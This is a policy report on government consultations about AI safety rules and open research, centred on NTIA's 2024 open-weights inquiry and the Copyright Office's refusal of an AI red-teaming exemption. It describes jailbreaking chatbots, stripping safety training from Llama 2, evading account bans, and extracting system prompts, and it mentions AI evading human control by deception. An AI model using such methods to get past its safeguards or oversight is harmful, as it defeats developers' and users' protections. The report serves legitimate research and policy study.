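# Public consultations on AI safety regulation and their effect on open research

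## How governments consult on AI rules and how those rules can reach research

Governments that plan to regulate artificial intelligence usually hold a consultation first, in which a public body formally invites outsiders to comment. Companies, academics, members of the public and civil society (non-profit groups such as rights organisations, campaigns and public-interest institutes) reply. A recurring worry in consultations on AI safety since 2023 is that rules written with a handful of large companies in mind may also apply to a university group that trains its own model, a volunteer who publishes one, or an outside researcher who tests a company's product for faults.

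Whether raising this concern changes anything depends partly on what the form of consultation requires of officials, which ranges from almost nothing to answering objections in public.

### What governments owe to those who comment

US federal agencies face the strictest procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to create, amend or repeal a rule must normally go through notice and comment. It publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and lets any interested person comment, typically for at least 30 days. It must review the comments, and it publishes its responses with the final rule, which generally cannot take effect for another 30 days. The agency does not have to change the rule in response to comments, but ignoring a serious objection is risky because a court may strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily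 or skipped a required step, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The comments go into a docket, the public file of the proceeding. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used dockets to work out who brings which evidence to AI regulators.

The Act does not require an agency to take comments on guidance documents or on matters relating to grants and contracts. Federal grants fund much of the science done at universities, so an agency can attach a safety condition to that money without a comment period.

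An agency can also skip the comment period if it finds for "good cause" that the ordinary procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts scrutinise such findings, and agencies that rely on them often take comments after publication instead (Congressional Research Service, 2025). They usually do this through an interim final rule, which takes effect while comments are still arriving. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body on procedure, recommends a comment period of at least 30 days, and in most cases 60, in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024). A new final rule should then answer every significant comment and confirm, modify or withdraw the interim one.

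Agencies sometimes issue a rule first and ask for comments afterwards. *Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (2016) cites a count by Congress's auditors of 123 major rules that agencies issued without first proposing them. The agencies later asked for comments on 77 of these and followed up with a new final rule on 51. The figures are old, but they suggest how limited a commenter's influence can be once a rule is in force, since no new final rule had followed in about a third of the cases where an agency asked for comments.

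A request for information is an agency's call for evidence or views that proposes no rule (some agencies call it a request for comment), so the duty to publish responses alongside a final rule does not arise. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* lists such requests among the ways to supplement notice and comment. NIST, the US standards institute, recently asked about AI systems that act on a user's behalf in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, then reported for NIST that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, and that they saw a role for government in guidance, information-sharing and standards. People can respond to such a request early, while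 officials are still deciding what the problem is, but with no draft text yet, researchers cannot point to a clause that would affect their work.

None of these duties binds a legislature. People who want to change a bill write to its sponsors, testify at hearings and negotiate over wording, which takes staff. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a "capacity gap" here: open-source developers won changes to recent California bills, but only because someone with technical and legal expertise was there to ask for them.

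In the European Union the Commission, which proposes EU laws, follows consultation rules that it wrote for itself. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023) sets these periods:

- 12 weeks for a public consultation with a questionnaire, while the Commission is preparing an initiative
- 8 weeks for feedback on a legislative proposal that the Commission has adopted
- 4 weeks for feedback on draft delegated and implementing acts, the secondary rules that fill in the detail of a law

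The European Commission publishes the contributions it receives but doesn't reply to them individually. For a consultation on a new initiative, it must also report on how far it took the views into account. The EU's AI Act is already law, so much of what remains to be settled is detail, which gets a short comment period. The Commission took comments on its draft rules for conducting proceedings under the Act, including enforcement, from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation* (2026). It allowed five weeks for comments on a draft about regulatory sandboxes, the supervised settings in which developers can try out AI systems, according to its announcement *Commission seeks feedback on draft implementing act to establish AI regulatory sandboxes*.

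The rules that set longer consultation periods are also being relaxed. Under the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Commission may cut the standard 12 weeks by up to six when it runs other consultations on the same initiative, and it will try to consult the public only once on each. It can also depart from its rules when a matter is urgent. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found maladministration in three cases where the Commission had claimed urgency, a term its rules did not define, and had left out steps such as public consultations. Those cases concerned corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy, but AI proposals go through the same rules. The Ombudsman closed the cases and promised to look again once the Commission has revised its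 rules.

The AI Act adds another instrument, the code of practice. Independent experts chair the drafting, and AI model companies, academics and civil society groups comment on successive drafts. Ordinary feedback periods do not give participants this repeated access to the working text. Companies choose whether to sign, but those that do can use the code to show that they meet duties under the Act.

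British governments have traditionally consulted through white papers and green papers. A white paper sets out proposals for future legislation, sometimes with a draft bill, and UK Parliament's *White Papers* describes it as a basis for further consultation. The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper* classifies green papers as the consultation documents. *Consultation Principles 2018*, the government's guidance to departments, asks them to consult while a policy is at a formative stage and to publish a response within 12 weeks or explain the delay. The guidance has no legal force, but the courts apply the "Gunning principles", which are named after a 1985 case and have been endorsed, according to the New Law Journal, as a "prescription for fairness". These require a public body that consults to do so while its proposals are still open to change, give enough reasons for an intelligent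 reply, allow adequate time and take the replies conscientiously into account.

In September 2026, the UK government hardened its position on whether it has to consult at all. In the UK Government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), three senior ministers told their colleagues that "there is no general duty of consultation". They said formal consultation should go ahead where a statute requires it, where leaving it out would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for it. Even an earlier promise to consult can be reconsidered. The UK Government's *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*, published the same week, put the number of consultation duties in the statute book at around 7,000, and the ministers' letter says the government wants to repeal most of them. Researchers can therefore no longer assume that a formal consultation will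 precede a British AI rule, although the government promised new guidance on public participation for the autumn.

People can also give their views through Parliament. Its select committees, groups of members who examine a policy area, call for written evidence and then publish reports. The government has undertaken to answer those reports within two months when possible, according to UK Parliament. It replies to the committee and doesn't have to respond to witnesses whose points were left out of the report. UK Parliament's *Timeliness of Government responses to Select Committee reports* (2022) also records complaints from committee chairs about late and thin replies.

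### What open research covers

Open research is work whose methods, results, code or models are public, so that others can check it and build on it. Its most familiar outputs are papers, datasets and software, but it also produces open-weight models. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if its data and code are not public.

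Some academics also train small models from scratch. Many more fine-tune a model made by somebody else, which means training it a little further on their own data. This makes them downstream developers, people who modify or build on another party's model. Independent testers, who do not work for a model's developer, examine the model for safety problems. If its weights are open, they can look inside the model, alter it and rerun the same experiment years later, but if it is closed, they can do only what the company's service and terms of use allow.

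These activities depend on one another, so a rule that targets only one of them can still affect the others. If companies stop publishing weights, academic model builders lose their starting material and testers lose their best access. Slater points out that open-source licences are permanent, so the original developer cannot take the software back from people who have downloaded it. This makes open models dependable for research, but it also means that nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

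### How a safety rule reaches research

AI rules rarely name universities, and most often reach them through a broad definition of "developer". If the term covers anyone who trains or modifies a model, it covers even a doctoral student who fine-tunes one.

A California law from outside AI shows the mechanism. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to collect a user's age when the user sets up an account and to pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts, and the law also appeared to put duties on people who had only contributed code. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the text to exclude software components and anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence to copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater, who describes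 the case, thinks many technology bills make the same mistake of assuming that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens next.

Reporting rules may require developers to file safety plans, describe training runs or notify officials of incidents. A filing takes about as much work for a small model as for a large one, so a company with a compliance department can handle it but a laboratory of five people may not. Licensing goes further by requiring permission before someone trains or releases a model. Researchers try many variants and drop most of them, so waiting for approval before each one would slow their work badly even if the regulator always said yes.

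Liability for downstream use makes a developer legally responsible for what others do with its model. A company that runs its model as an online service can watch for abuse and cut off a user. A university that has posted a model's weights can do neither, so its lawyers may advise against posting them. Slater proposes tying duties to an actor's actual knowledge and control, which would leave publishers of open models with duties they can perform, such as testing and documentation before release.

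Rules restrict open research most directly when they limit the publication of weights, training data or methods. Such limits forbid the sharing that makes the research open, and researchers cannot avoid them by completing more paperwork.

Some rules affect researchers indirectly. A company may respond to a rule that applies only to it by withdrawing its open-weight models or tightening its terms of use, which harms academics who relied on those models. A research exemption does not prevent this, because the rule never applied to the researchers.

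### Research exemptions and their weak points

A research exemption is a clause that frees some research from a rule. Legislators can define the exempt research by who does it, its purpose, its stage or its size.

Exempting certain actors, such as accredited universities, is easy to administer, but it leaves out independent researchers and non-profit laboratories. It is also awkward to apply when a university trains a model jointly with a company, and it gives companies a reason to route work through universities. California's revised age law defines exempt actors by the licence they use. This covers volunteers, but on its face it would also exempt a large corporation that distributes its system on the same terms.

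An exemption based on purpose, such as one for "scientific research" or non-commercial work, is closer to the intuition behind sparing research. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, takes a related approach. Slater notes that it largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But a project can have several purposes, and they can change. Others can use a model built to study protein folding for something else, and officials who must judge a project's purpose have only the researcher's description to rely on.

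Lawmakers can exempt a stage of AI development from regulation, usually everything before a model reaches the market or the public. This suits companies that experiment in private before selling a product, but open research ends in publication, so its protection may end just as others can start using the work. People worried about accidents or misuse inside laboratories also object, because the exemption covers the period they want someone to monitor.

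Size is the most popular yardstick for AI, and the measure is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount above which legal duties apply, so that everything below it is exempt. The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is 2 operations. Working backwards to find out how every parameter should change costs roughly twice as much, which adds 4. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.) A model of 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs

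6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

A university group that trains a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch would use about 1/1,200 of the computation needed to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. To reach the threshold on the same data, the model would need more than 8 trillion parameters.

Fine-tuning complicates this because the outcome depends on whether the law counts the original training run. Suppose a group downloads a model of 1 trillion parameters whose original training used 10^26 operations, and trains it on another billion tokens. The group's own share is 6 × 10^12 × 10^9, or 6 × 10^21 operations, which is 0.006 per cent of the threshold. The group is exempt if the law counts only that share, but it exceeds the threshold as soon as it starts training if the law adds the original run.

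Compute is also only a rough proxy for danger. A small model trained on hazardous biological data might worry a regulator more than a large one trained on novels. And as training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable systems unless regulators keep lowering it.

### The case for covering research and the case for sparing it

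Supporters of covering research argue that a model's abilities do not depend on who trained it. If a set of weights could help someone build a weapon, it could do so just as well when downloaded from a university's website, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published. An exemption would also give companies a reason to call their products research previews. Some of the harm that safety rules target could happen before any release, through theft or an experiment that goes wrong, and the regulator would not see it if research were exempt. These supporters would accept lighter duties for small laboratories, but not a full exemption.

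The opposing case is that a rule that treats everyone alike may weaken independent scrutiny of AI companies. Companies know their own systems best, and Tran and colleagues describe a worry among scholars that this advantage lets industry steer its regulators. Academics and outside testers help check that influence, but they are the least able to pay for compliance, so a uniform rule may drive some of them out while the companies stay. Most academic models are also far smaller than frontier models, the most capable of their time, and many harms depend on how someone deploys a model, which the researcher who published it does not control. Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the risk that a released model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. People who think this risk is small will see little reason to burden a laboratory. Slater firmly supports openness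 but does not ask for a blanket exemption, and would match each legal duty to what the person under it can know and control.

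## The 2024 US request for comment on open model weights

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, to recommend a policy on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA first had to ask companies, academics, civil society and others about the risks and benefits of these models. Because it was preparing advice and not a rule, NTIA issued a request for comment and had no duty to answer the people who wrote in.

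### Which models the order covered

The order called these models "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many different tasks, and a dual-use technology can do harm as well as good. The report that came out of the consultation, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), repeats the order's definition. A model met it if it:

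- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (training on raw material that nobody has labelled)
- had at least tens of billions of parameters
- applied across a wide range of contexts
- performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

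In practice NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the minimum. That excluded the 7-billion-parameter models that a university group might train from scratch, but also some models that worry safety researchers. Evo, which works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about 7 billion parameters, and people were already using image generators below the minimum to make child sexual abuse material. The minimum was also quickly becoming outdated. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model met the minimum.

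A restriction would therefore have affected most academics as users of large open models, not as developers.

### The request and who answered it

The request, NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, appeared in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024, with comments due by 27 March. It contained nine numbered questions and 43 sub-questions, ranging from how to define "open" to whether anyone can regain control of weights after release. Several bore directly on research. NTIA asked how open models help science and teaching, which parts of a model outsiders need to test it, and whether the order's compute threshold of 10^26 operations would stay useful.

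Commenters could answer as few questions as they liked, and most concentrated on one or two. NTIA counted 332 comments. The governance scholar Susan Ariel Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, removed duplicates and arrived at 326, which she sorted by type of respondent:

| Respondents | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks, university groups and research institutes | 25 | 8% |
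| Non-profits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

About a third of the individuals (81) were anonymous, though some gave a profession such as artist, systems engineer or teacher. Most respondents supported open models, though many also listed risks. This is weak evidence of wider public opinion, because people with a stake in the technology were most likely to respond. Aaronson cites a 2023 online poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported open-sourcing powerful models, 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The poll's wording mentioned biological weapons, which may have reduced support, but the gap between support and opposition is large.

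### What the commenters argued

NTIA quoted dozens of the submissions in the endnotes to its report, and the arguments about research are easiest to follow there.

Academics mostly defended access to weights. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who had already written about open models for Stanford University, told NTIA that several kinds of research on security, safety and interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers) require access to model weights. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (AIPGWG, 2024) described open models as part of a longer tradition of sharing the data, code and infrastructure that science depends on. It accepted that safety and security sometimes justify controlling access, and asked the government to fund studies of how much risk openness adds.

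EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models, cited work by researchers including Nicholas Carlini on how language models memorise harmful material from their training data. The researchers had written that this work "would not have been possible" without EleutherAI's public dataset and models. EleutherAI argued that even researchers at a company like Google, which has its own models, sometimes need another organisation's open model.

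The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that a developer who does not publish weights can still let others use a model by running it as an online service. But academic laboratories make most of the AI tools for designing biological molecules, and many of them lack the time, money and equipment to maintain such a service. If they were told to offer controlled access instead of weights, some might offer no access at all.

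The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also an academic group, worried about the same biological tools. It wrote that somebody had fine-tuned Evo on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans less than a month after the model's release. It concluded that a developer's choice to leave dangerous abilities out of an open model is "far from final". It wanted the government to draft export controls on open models in advance, for use if the danger became real, but did not ask for them to be imposed in 2024.

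OpenAI said it believed in open-source AI and had published the weights of some of its models, but it defended keeping others closed because control over a model had let it study and reduce risks that it discovered only after release. It also reported disrupting hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT. Databricks, which sells data processing and hosting, thought open weights should be allowed "even at the frontier level" and said the biggest risks it saw would come from prohibiting them. Each position suited the company's business. OpenAI's evidence is still relevant, but showing that closed release has an advantage does not justify banning open release.

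Civil society groups also differed. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) argued that open models allow research on interpretability, security and watermarking that closed ones do not. It mentioned researchers who had used Mistral 7B's weights to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. It also discussed whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech might limit the government's power to stop people publishing weights.

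The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit in Berkeley, focused on a different danger, that people could lose control of powerful autonomous systems. This concern leads naturally to limits before release, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Anthony Barrett's comment described one such limit. Developers would first offer a model through a controlled service, wait long enough for serious problems to appear, and publish the weights only once they were confident enough in their risk management.

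### The marginal risk test

Many commenters, including some who disagreed about much else, urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk. One NTIA endnote quotes 17 of them, among them Meta, Microsoft, CDT and the Johns Hopkins centre. NTIA's version of the test makes three comparisons, and a risk counts only if it passes all three.

Suppose the worry is that a new open-weight model will help an amateur plan a biological attack.

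1. Compare it with a similar model whose weights stay private. If the closed model would give the amateur the same help, publishing the weights has added nothing. If the open one gives more, for instance because users can strip out its safeguards, the difference counts. NTIA cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.
2. Compare it with other technology, such as search engines and models too small to meet the definition. Information that the amateur could find just as easily in these places does not count.
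3. Compare it with the open models already in circulation. Nobody can take those back, so a restriction can prevent only the extra risk that the new model brings.

NTIA applied the same comparisons to benefits. It counted experiments that require looking inside a model or altering it as a benefit of open models, but not research that people could do equally well through a company's online service.

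The test keeps regulators from blaming open models for dangers that come from AI in general, or from the internet. But the third comparison creates a weakness. Suppose an amateur's chance of success is 2 in 1,000 with existing tools, and each new open model adds another 1 in 1,000. A regulator who looks only at the latest increase may approve ten releases in a row, because each adds so little to the one before. The chance would then be 12 in 1,000, six times the original, although nobody had approved an increase of that size.

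Judging a model by the risk it adds to those already released makes sense for a single decision, since refusing a tenth model would not undo the other nine, but it is a poor way to govern a series of releases. It would be better to keep this marginal test and add a limit on total risk, agreed in advance, that does not change with each release. NTIA partly did this by recommending thresholds for specific dangers. It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another equally unsafe one. But it wanted the government to consider intervening when a threshold had been crossed "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". Under that wording, many small increases could together cross the threshold without any single release being bad enough to stop.

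Timing is also a problem because researchers mostly study models that are already released, so proof that a model is too dangerous to publish may arrive after its publication. NTIA acknowledged this and proposed treating the best closed models as an early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one.

Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to match closed ones. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts models for download, observed that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one, but it gave no general timetable. Other estimates in NTIA's endnotes range from six months to a year and a half. Stability AI, a developer of open models, thought the gap was shrinking, because an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival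 GPT-3.5. Meta said no general estimate was possible. If the gap was closer to eight months, the government would have had very little time to test a closed model, agree that it was dangerous and find the legal authority to act.

### What NTIA recommended

In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered three policies: restricting the weights of some models, monitoring them while preparing to act, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. It chose monitoring because it concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

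The government would first collect evidence through research, audits and, where appropriate, compulsory disclosure by developers. Officials would then compare it with thresholds for particular risks. If a model crossed one, the government could restrict access to its weights or intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling the materials a weapon requires. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to do much of this.

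An appendix uses a grid to illustrate how officials might make such a decision for weapons. They would ask how much training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. Restricting the weights is always an option if an average adult or a hobbyist could make the weapon, and never an option if the work takes a specialised doctorate. If it takes a master's degree, the answer depends on the materials, and the suggested response is to do nothing when the law already regulates them heavily. NTIA offered these entries as an example of the reasoning, not as proposed policy.

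Research was one of NTIA's main reasons for not restricting weights immediately. It argued that a ban would make it harder for researchers, regulators and civil society to learn about the technology and gather the evidence needed for a later decision. It thought access to weights was necessary for most useful testing of foundation models, though not sufficient for exhaustive testing. It therefore also asked the government to help independent researchers access some closed models and to support outside work with grants and computing time.

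NTIA wanted the government to decide which dual-use models should undergo testing before anyone publishes their weights. This requirement could eventually have applied to some academic publishers, such as a university consortium that trained a large enough model. NTIA also cautioned that the benefits to research might be limited, because a group can do little with weights if it lacks the data and computing power to work with them.

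### Did the comments matter?

Aaronson criticised NTIA for informing and consulting people without engaging with them. It publicised the request mainly through speeches to Washington policy organisations, and it did not show how the comments had influenced its advice to the president. She wrote that the final report included no details about the public response. When she tried to ask the staff about this, NTIA agreed to a conversation in October 2024 but then cancelled it. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) repeats the criticism in a comparison with Australia and Colombia.

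Her claim that the report gave no details goes too far, because the endnotes name and quote a large number of commenters. Many of their arguments are easy to find in the main text as well:

- NTIA adopted the marginal risk test and noted that commenters generally agreed with it.
- The case that weights are essential to research on safety and interpretability became one of its main objections to restrictions.
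- Its overall advice to hold off but prepare is close to what the Johns Hopkins centre had asked for.
- It reported OpenAI's account of stopping hostile users, then observed that those users had chosen a closed model even though open ones existed.
- It listed staged release, which Barrett had proposed, as one form that a restriction could take, and did not recommend it.
- It mentioned the free speech argument and advised legal analysis before any restriction.

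NTIA gave the least attention to loss of human control, the danger MIRI focused on. It wrote in an endnote that AI agents still lacked the abilities that such a loss would probably require, and that it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth".

It is hard to tell whether an argument in a report came from a comment, as the marginal risk test shows. Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, said in a speech on 21 March 2024, before the comment period closed, that the agency had already learned the importance of focusing on marginal risks. But NTIA had asked in the request itself how the dangers of open models compared with those of closed models, other software and other sources of information. Bommasani and colleagues had also published on the subject before the request went out. The comments may have done more to confirm NTIA's approach than to create it.

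The core of Aaronson's complaint therefore holds. NTIA did not say how many people took each side, explain why it found one submission more persuasive than another, or identify anything it had changed its mind about. Its endnotes mainly name companies, institutes and trade groups, although individuals sent three-quarters of the comments. Organisations that commented could search the endnotes for their names and get some idea of how NTIA had used their evidence, but most individuals could learn only that it had received their comments.

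### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Nothing changed immediately for researchers who used or published open models, because NTIA's report had never had legal force and had recommended no immediate restrictions. NTIA's monitoring plan was more vulnerable because it relied on the order's requirement that developers of certain powerful models give the government their safety test results, and the revocation removed the basis for that requirement.

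A further order three days later directed agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. In April 2025 Aaronson still thought it unclear whether the new administration would support open-source AI. The administration's AI Action Plan endorsed open models that July, so the permissive half of NTIA's advice outlasted Biden's order, but the preparations for possible limits lost much of their support. The disagreement continued, and by August 2026 Microsoft (2026) was again arguing publicly for open weights as new proposals to restrict them circulated.

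## The US copyright proceeding on testing AI models for safety

While NTIA was asking whether to restrict open models, researchers who study closed models were asking another part of the US government for permission. They wanted to test commercial AI services for bias and other harms without risking a lawsuit under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law meant to protect creative work from digital piracy.

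Section 1201 makes it illegal to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to someone who breaks a lock only to study a program. Copyright owners can sue, and some wilful violations for profit are crimes.

Congress created some permanent exemptions and a way to add temporary ones. Every three years, the Copyright Office takes petitions from the public. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, consults NTIA and advises the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions for the next three years. Petitioners have to prove that the ban hinders lawful uses of a type of work, or probably will during those three years. The first round ended in 2000 with two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201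 Rulemaking* (2024). One of them, for good-faith security research, became the model for the AI request.

### The petition and its supporters

In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no legal wording and did not take part in the hearing, so other groups developed the case. They included HackerOne, a company that works with independent security testers, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for such testers. These groups widened the request from bias to "trustworthiness" research, which also covered toxic output, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics joined them.

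The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of exempting good-faith research on harmful AI outputs. It thought the security exemption might be too narrow for AI research on other kinds of harm. Harley Geiger, who coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, read parts of the department's letter in April 2024 at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). Senator Mark Warner also sent a letter stressing the value of the research.

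The supporters offered several examples of researchers running into trouble:

- A team testing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a chatbot to produce something its developer has tried to prevent, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study. Ernie was optimised for Chinese, and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts.
- The artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned Southen, who opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those as well.
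- Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, told the hearing that researchers in the same laboratory had considered a study of OpenAI's systems. They emailed the company, got no answer, and worried about being sued if they broke its terms.
- Ilona Cohen of HackerOne described testers who are hired to examine one company's product and find a fault in another company's underlying model. Some were unsure whether they could safely report it.

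Longpre also pointed to an open letter in which more than 350 people from the research community called for better protection.

### The opponents

Most of the opposition came from the entertainment industry. The trade bodies for film, recorded music, news publishing and video games objected, as did the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. ACT, a trade association for app developers, also objected. No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name.

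The entertainment groups mainly feared that the exemption would apply to their own products. The proposed text covered programs on any device "on which an AI system operates", and Michael Ayers, who spoke for the Blu-ray licensing body, asked whether that included a disc player that uses AI to sharpen the picture. Geiger said it did, and called testing such a tool for racial bias a "terrific example". His answer probably didn't reassure the disc companies, because such testing might require breaking the player's encryption, which they wanted to prevent.

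Morgan Reed of ACT raised the problem of distinguishing researchers from criminals. Reed said a company sees a tester who does not contact it first as "a potentially malicious hacker", and thought it should put every possible barrier in that person's way. Geiger replied that companies could keep all their barriers and continue suspending accounts, since an exemption would only protect good-faith researchers from liability under section 1201 afterwards.

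That answered Reed's objection but made another harder to answer. Steven Englund, the lawyer for the film, music, news and games groups, argued that if fear of breaking a company's terms was stopping projects, "nothing else is going to matter", because the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract. He had also searched the open letter for section 1201 and found no mention of it. Longpre replied that the letter did mention fear of legal reprisal, and had left out particular statutes because it was written for a whole community.

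### Why the Register recommended refusal

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption in October 2024. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. She considered only AI services that companies run online, because supporters had shown evidence of obstruction only for those and not for models that researchers can download, such as Meta's Llama 2.

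The request failed on causation. Section 1201 applies only if someone circumvents a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. A measure does this if it ordinarily requires people to supply information or apply some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. The Register applied this test to the three barriers that researchers had described.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
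|---|---|---|
| Account login | Open a new account after a ban, or borrow a colleague's | The login works as intended, because the researcher enters valid details. Hacking the login would be different. |
| Limit on the number of requests | Wait longer between requests, or switch internet addresses | The limit asks users to hold back, not to supply anything to get in. Waiting complies with it. |
| Safeguards against harmful output | Write jailbreak prompts, or fine-tune the model | Countless ordinary prompts pass through, and nothing showed that the system processes a jailbreak differently. |

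Most federal trial courts that had considered the first question agreed that using valid login details, even without permission, is not circumvention. The Register noted that safeguards are unreliable as locks. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60 per cent of phishing-related content even though nobody was attacking them, and other researchers had accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes.

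The Register's central distinction was between barriers that come from section 1201 and barriers that come from a company's control of its own service. Suppose a company suspends a researcher's account after a series of jailbreak tests, and the researcher opens another one to continue. The company can suspend that account too, sue for breach of contract if its terms allow only one account per person, or try a claim under section 1201. An exemption would remove only the risk of a section 1201 claim, which the Register thought would probably fail anyway. She added that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar activities without one were illegal.

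The supporters reasonably replied that the threat of section 1201 might deter people even if a lawsuit would fail. The Register agreed that they did not need to show an actual legal threat, but she wanted at least one specific project that someone had abandoned because of this law. Southen had finished the Midjourney project, and the jailbreak team never said that section 1201 had stopped it from getting around Baidu's bans. The Register also pointed to published studies of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard that had met no apparent trouble.

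Published studies are weak evidence that nobody was deterred, because abandoned projects rarely produce papers. But by law, the people asking for an exemption bear the burden of proof, and their evidence was mostly about account bans and terms of use.

NTIA agreed with this reasoning about new accounts and request limits, but thought some jailbreaks could violate section 1201, such as a prompt that extracts the system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives its model) when the company has trained the model to keep it secret. It also found the academics' accounts of deterrence credible, and argued that breaching a user agreement may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201. A researcher might therefore be willing to risk breaching an agreement but not violating the statute. This is the best answer to the Register's argument about causation, though it still needed an example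 of a researcher who had made that choice.

The supporters had also asked for an exemption that applied only to lawfully acquired devices or to research the system's operator had authorised, which would not have helped researchers who lacked that authorisation. NTIA proposed dropping the condition, but the Register said she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption for using other people's servers without permission. She would have had to consider abuse and the cost of running the models, which might affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services.

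The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the refusal of the proposed exemption was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register suggested that Congress might want to act.

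### What researchers gained from the refusal

At the hearing, Geiger had said that if jailbreak prompts did not count as circumvention, the Office should say so in writing. The Office did so, and Geiger and Tanvi Chopra welcomed this in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* (red teaming means probing a system as an attacker would). They argued that a researcher threatened under section 1201 over a jailbreak or a second account could now cite the Office's analysis.

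They also said that this falls short of an exemption. The Register described what was likely on the evidence before her, and a court could decide otherwise. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for bias probably remains illegal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, also still applies and lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation.

Still, the researchers learned much more about how officials had treated their arguments than the people who wrote to NTIA about open models did. The Register wrote 34 pages on the request, answered the main submissions by name, and explained which evidence did not persuade her and why.

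### Safe harbours offered by companies

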